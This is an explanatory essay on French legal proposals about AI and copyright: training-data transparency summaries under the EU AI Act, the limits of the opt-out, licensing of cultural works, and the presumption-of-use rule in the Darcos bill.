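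Bouverot's remarks to OPECST in March 2024, before the counter-report appeared, are the nearest thing to a reply from the commission. She said that the members had examined the risks in a spirit of "reasoned optimism", and that France needed places where researchers could study those risks independently of the large technology companies. She regretted not having treated AI's effect on the environment better.

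## What has she proposed on transparency and payment for works used by AI?

The AI commission could only recommend transparency, but the AI Act, which the EU adopted three months after the commission's report, made it compulsory for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 53 requires these providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way of finding and respecting opt-outs. It also requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and also apply to companies that release their models under free and open licences.

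The summary's usefulness depends on what counts as "sufficiently detailed". If a company listed only "publicly available web pages", a novelist could not tell from the summary whether it had copied her book. According to the Ville de Paris record of the June 2024 hearing, Bensamoun was already working on how the Act would apply to culture and the media. The Minister of Culture asked her to clarify what the summary should contain and to draft a template that France could propose in Brussels.

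### The ingredients but not the recipe

Bensamoun and Lionel Ferreira, a member of the Conseil d'État, presented *Implementation of the European regulation establishing harmonized rules on artificial intelligence* to the CSPLA on 9 December 2024, after six months' work. Frédéric Pascal, a professor of applied mathematics, assisted them.

According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help rights holders and others enforce their rights, and it should be comprehensive in scope while protecting trade secrets. Bensamoun and Ferreira reconciled these aims by comparing training to cooking. A provider should publish the full list of ingredients, meaning the content, but can keep the recipe secret, including how it filtered the data and cut text into the small units that a model processes. They read the word "summary" as letting a provider be brief only about its methods.

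That argument is ingenious but open to dispute. The Act asks for a summary "about the content used for training", which naturally means that the provider may summarise the content itself. A competitor could also learn much from a complete list of sources, even without the recipe.

The level of detail in their template depends on the type of content. For works in the public domain or under a free licence, a general description is enough, with identifiers if they exist. For everything else, the provider must explain how it collected the material and on what legal basis. It must also document the datasets it used and, for material taken from the internet, list the web addresses and collection dates. The dates would let a publisher that had opted out see whether the company copied its site before or after the opt-out. The summary would also name a contact for rights holders and mention any commercial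 agreements.

Bensamoun and Ferreira treated the two duties in Article 53 as two parts of one obligation, so they wanted the summary to cover respect for opt-outs as well. They also accepted that, with the recipe kept secret, the list would show possible rather than actual use, because a provider might list a novel that it later filtered out. The provider could then explain this to the rights holder directly or through a complaints procedure at the AI Office.

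The template that the European Commission published in July 2025 follows these proposals on opt-outs by requiring providers to describe how they respect them. It requires much less detail on sources. For scraped material, providers don't have to list individual pages, only the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content, with a lower threshold for small companies, so a small publisher's site may never appear.

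### Why the opt-out fails rights holders

Bensamoun was already studying what to do if transparency fell short. Rachida Dati, then Minister of Culture, had asked her and Joëlle Farchy to study how AI companies could pay for cultural works. According to the Ministère de la Culture, Dati considered the opt-out insufficient and shared the AI commission's worry about mass opt-outs. Farchy covered the economic part with Bastien Blain. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2025) covered the legal part in *La rémunération des contenus culturels utilisés par les systèmes d'IA*, which they presented to the CSPLA on 23 June 2025.

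Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier first object to the opt-out on practical grounds. It has no standard technical form, and press publishers report that AI companies do not always respect it. Rights holders cannot attach it to every copy of a work, because other people post many of the copies online. An opt-out also does not help much when the copy is pirated, and they cite reports that a large technology company trained a model on a pirate library of more than 7.5 million books and 81 million scientific articles.

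The European Commission was considering a central register of opt-outs. Rights holders worried that companies would treat any work missing from the register as free to use. They would then have to register their opt-outs to protect their works. Bensamoun and Farchy had warned about this kind of formality in 2020, and the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids it.

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier also doubt that the exception covers generative AI at all. They argue that nobody foresaw its effect when European legislators added it, and they cite Bensamoun's own 2020 report on bringing it into French law as evidence of how little was at stake for the cultural sector then. Even if the exception covers the first stage of training, they think it cannot cover a system that looks up documents to answer a question, because such a system uses the documents rather than analysing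 them to build a model.

These legal doubts are weaker than the practical ones. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier concede that the AI Act seems to confirm the link between training and the exception. In a case between a press publisher and Google, a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training reproduces works and whether the exception applies. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier expected a ruling in late 2026 or early 2027.

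They did not want to wait for it. In their view, the EU had made the same mistake in 2000, when it gave hosting providers a protected status before the large video platforms existed. Rights holders needed almost two decades to get part of that protection removed, in Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, and many platforms negotiated only after that. Bensamoun wrote about this hosting problem in 2011, and it explains much of her urgency. AI adds a further difficulty because, while a platform can take down a film, companies cannot yet reliably remove what a trained model has learned from it.

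### Licences, not a levy

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier want AI companies to buy licences. Rights holders would negotiate directly or, if they preferred, through a collecting society. They reject four other models:

- an extended collective licence, in which a society's contract also binds rights holders who are not members;
- compulsory collective management, in which only a society can negotiate;
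- a statutory licence, in which the law grants permission and rights holders receive payment;
- an exception with compensation, like the French levy on private copying.

All four weaken the right to refuse, and the last two remove it. The law sometimes replaces that right with a payment, but for reasons such as private life or public access to libraries. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier see no comparable reason here, since the aim would be to help a commercial activity grow. They also rely on a March 2025 Court of Justice judgment about Belgium's national orchestra. The court held that a government could not transfer performers' exclusive rights by regulation without the performers' consent unless an EU exception allowed it. France could not create a new exception on its own.

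The best case against Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier's position is in a study for the European Parliament that they cite. It argues that individual licensing cannot work at the scale and speed of AI training, and proposes an EU exception for training together with a right to fair payment that authors could not sign away. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reply that nobody is suggesting a separate contract for each work, which would be impractical. They say collecting societies and technical intermediaries could license whole catalogues and supply the files in a usable form.

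That addresses the problem of scale but not of bargaining power. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier saw many letters from rights holders offering to negotiate with AI companies, and most had gone unanswered. They blame legal uncertainty, secrecy about training data and, in some cases, badly organised catalogues. A supporter of the levy could conclude from the same letters that companies will not pay until the law makes them.

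Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier leave the price almost entirely to the parties. A single novel is worth little in the first stage of training, when a company needs huge quantities of text, and more when the company is specialising a model or looking up answers. French law normally gives authors a percentage of revenue, but allows a lump sum when nobody can work out what the percentage should apply to. They think this is often the case with AI. Software might recognise a tree from a Studio Ghibli film in a generated image, but it can't easily measure how much the studio's style influenced an image. They are interested in a proposal by GEMA, the German music society, for one payment on training and another on the revenue from AI-generated music, but suspect that the second would be hard to collect.

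### Helping rights holders prove their case

A company that expects to win in court has little reason to buy a licence, and rights holders usually cannot prove that it copied their works. Most of the legal proposals address this problem.

The mildest proposal is a charter of good practice, which Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier hoped would come out of the talks between AI companies and rights holders that the government opened in April 2025. They also propose an AI mediator, modelled on France's existing mediators for books, music and cinema. The mediator could demand information from an AI company, which could not refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. The mediator would keep the information confidential. The parties would have three months to settle. The company could withdraw from the mediation, but a court could later hold that against it.

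Existing French procedures are of limited help to rights holders. Before a trial, a judge can order a search for evidence without warning the other side, but the claimant has to explain why surprise is necessary. In one case, the courts held that a company had lost the benefit of surprise by sending warning letters. A rights holder who asks an AI company for an explanation may therefore hurt its chances of getting such an order. Copyright law has its own seizure procedure, which avoids this problem but requires the claimant to show that each work is original, which is nearly impossible for a catalogue of thousands.

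Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier suggest a new disclosure order. If a claimant showed that a work had plausibly been used without authorisation, the judge could require the AI company, or whoever supplied its data, to hand over relevant evidence, subject to confidentiality. They borrowed the idea from the EU's 2024 directive on defective products and from a draft directive on AI liability, which the European Commission abandoned in February 2025. They also propose letting collecting societies, unions and associations bring group actions on behalf of rights holders.

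### The presumption of use

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier's best-known proposal is the presumption of use. Some rights holders were already calling for a rule under which a court would presume that an AI system had used a work if the system's output resembled it. They thought this test was too narrow, because a company could avoid the rule by adding filters or by training on even more works, so that no single one stood out. Resemblance is also weak evidence of which of fifty recordings of a song a company used.

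Under their draft, a court would presume use once there were "serious" indications of it, unless the provider proved otherwise. They list seven examples and leave judges free to add more:

- a crawler, the software that collects web pages, has visited the protected content;
- public training datasets contain protected works of the same kind;
- the output resembles the work;
- the output credits a rights holder, even wrongly;
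- the provider has admitted, in another case or in public, to using protected content;
- the system can produce content in the manner of the work or the rights holder;
- the provider has refused to give evidence to the AI mediator.

These signs vary widely in strength. An admission is good evidence. But public datasets contain plenty of novels, so almost any novelist could point to works "of the same kind". Judges need to read "serious" strictly enough to reject that sign on its own, or they would end up presuming the use of nearly every published novel.

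The rule also has to comply with EU law. EU countries may set their own rules of evidence, and in a 2017 case about a vaccine the Court of Justice allowed national judges to infer a defect from serious, specific and consistent evidence. But it ruled out a presumption that applied automatically once certain facts were present. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier accept that judges must stay free to assess the evidence. In 2023 the Court also rejected a presumption that transport companies with sound systems on board were playing music to the public. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reply that merely having a sound system does not involve copyright, whereas using works for AI undoubtedly does. "Undoubtedly" is too strong while that question is still before the Court in the Hungarian case.

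The presumption concerns only proof, and they insist that it should not be tied to a particular form of payment. It is meant mainly to work before any trial, because a company that knows it may have to prove it did not use a work has a reason to answer rightsholders' letters.

### From the report to the Darcos bill

Sixteen days after the CSPLA meeting, senators Evren, Darcos and Ouzoulias (2025) took up the idea in *Rapport d'information*, which recommended a three-step response. The Senate would first wait for the outcome of the government's talks. If the talks failed, senators would introduce a bill creating a presumption of use. If that failed too, France would tax the revenue AI companies earn in the country to compensate the cultural sector.

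The second step was a bill to establish a presumption of *exploitation*. Darcos (2026) reported on it for the Senate's culture committee on 1 April, in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation*, and the Senate passed it unanimously that month. In the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the text refers to a presumption of *utilisation* (use) instead. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier had also chosen *utilisation* for their draft, as a neutral term that would survive changes in technology.

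The bill's wording otherwise differs from theirs in important ways. It omits the list of seven examples. A single indication from the system's development, deployment or output is enough if it makes use of the work likely. The bill also omits the word "serious", which Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier had relied on to satisfy EU law. A judge must still decide whether use is likely, which may be enough to satisfy it. The version the Senate sent over would also apply to cases already before the courts.

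The committee text at the Assemblée nationale kept the same presumption. The Socialist group put the bill on the agenda for 19 November 2026, a day when it controlled the agenda, but the deputies ran out of time to examine it. The bill was still not law when Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée* (2026) reported the delay the next day.

### A publisher and a novel

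Suppose a French publisher types the first line of a novel into a chatbot, and the chatbot reproduces the next three pages almost word for word. The publisher sues the company that provides the model.

Today the publisher must show that it holds the rights and that the AI company copied the novel. Courts make it easier to show ownership by presuming, against an alleged infringer, that a business exploiting a work owns the rights in it if no author objects. To establish copying, the publisher can rely on the civil code, which already lets a judge infer a fact from serious, precise and consistent evidence. Three pages of near-identical text might well persuade a judge, but the publisher bears the risk if they don't. The AI company can suggest that the model learned the passages from reviews and fan sites, and wait for the publisher to prove otherwise.

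Under the bill, the publisher would still have to produce the three pages and convince the judge that, given those pages, the company probably used the novel. The judge would then have to presume that it did, and the company would have to prove otherwise, perhaps by showing the court a complete list of its training texts that doesn't include the novel.

The publisher could still lose, because the company could argue that the text and data mining exception allowed the copying. The court would then need to consider whether the company had lawful access to the novel and whether the publisher had opted out, neither of which the presumption settles.

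The bill would make more difference to a second publisher, whose novel the chatbot never reproduces. Its only evidence is server records showing that the company's crawler downloaded several chapters. A judge today might want more evidence, but under the bill these records could be enough to require the company to respond.

### The dispute over the bill

Supporters of the bill start from the fact that only AI companies have the evidence of whether, when and how they have used a work, as the Sénat points out. The Sénat also says that works are the one input these companies expect to get for free. The committee report at the Assemblée nationale adds that companies have harvested millions of works, almost always without permission or payment. This matters legally as well as morally, because Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier think a presumption should reflect what usually happens.

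One objection is that a company cannot prove it did not use a work. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reply that it can give the court its list of training content, in confidence, and let the court see what is missing. This works well for a company that collected its own data and kept records, but poorly for one that built its product on somebody else's model. The bill covers providers of AI systems as well as models, so a small French firm could face a presumption about training data it has never seen. Larger foreign developers, with better records and more lawyers, would cope more easily.

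Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier think the present uncertainty favours the largest companies, which can afford long trials, and that licences would give smaller ones some security. Licences may do that once there is a market for them, but until then small firms would bear the new burden of proof with few licences to buy.

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier also thought the presumption was unlikely to flood the courts, because a lawsuit costs too much for most individual rights holders and group actions could bring similar claims together. Their reasoning implies that an individual novelist would gain little from the presumption unless a society or publisher took up the case.

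Opponents at the Assemblée nationale argue that the bill departs from a framework the EU has already harmonised through the 2019 directive and the AI Act. Another amendment there raises the concern that a broad presumption could lead companies to stop relying on the text and data mining exception that EU law gives them. The exception would remain, so a company that had respected opt-outs could still say so, but it would have to do so in court more often, and some companies might prefer to avoid the French market or French works.

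Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier would prefer a European rule, which would reach further than a French one. They suggest reviving the AI liability directive or, failing that, revising the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. They expect revising the 2004 directive to be difficult because it would reopen the argument over how to balance copyright against individual freedoms.
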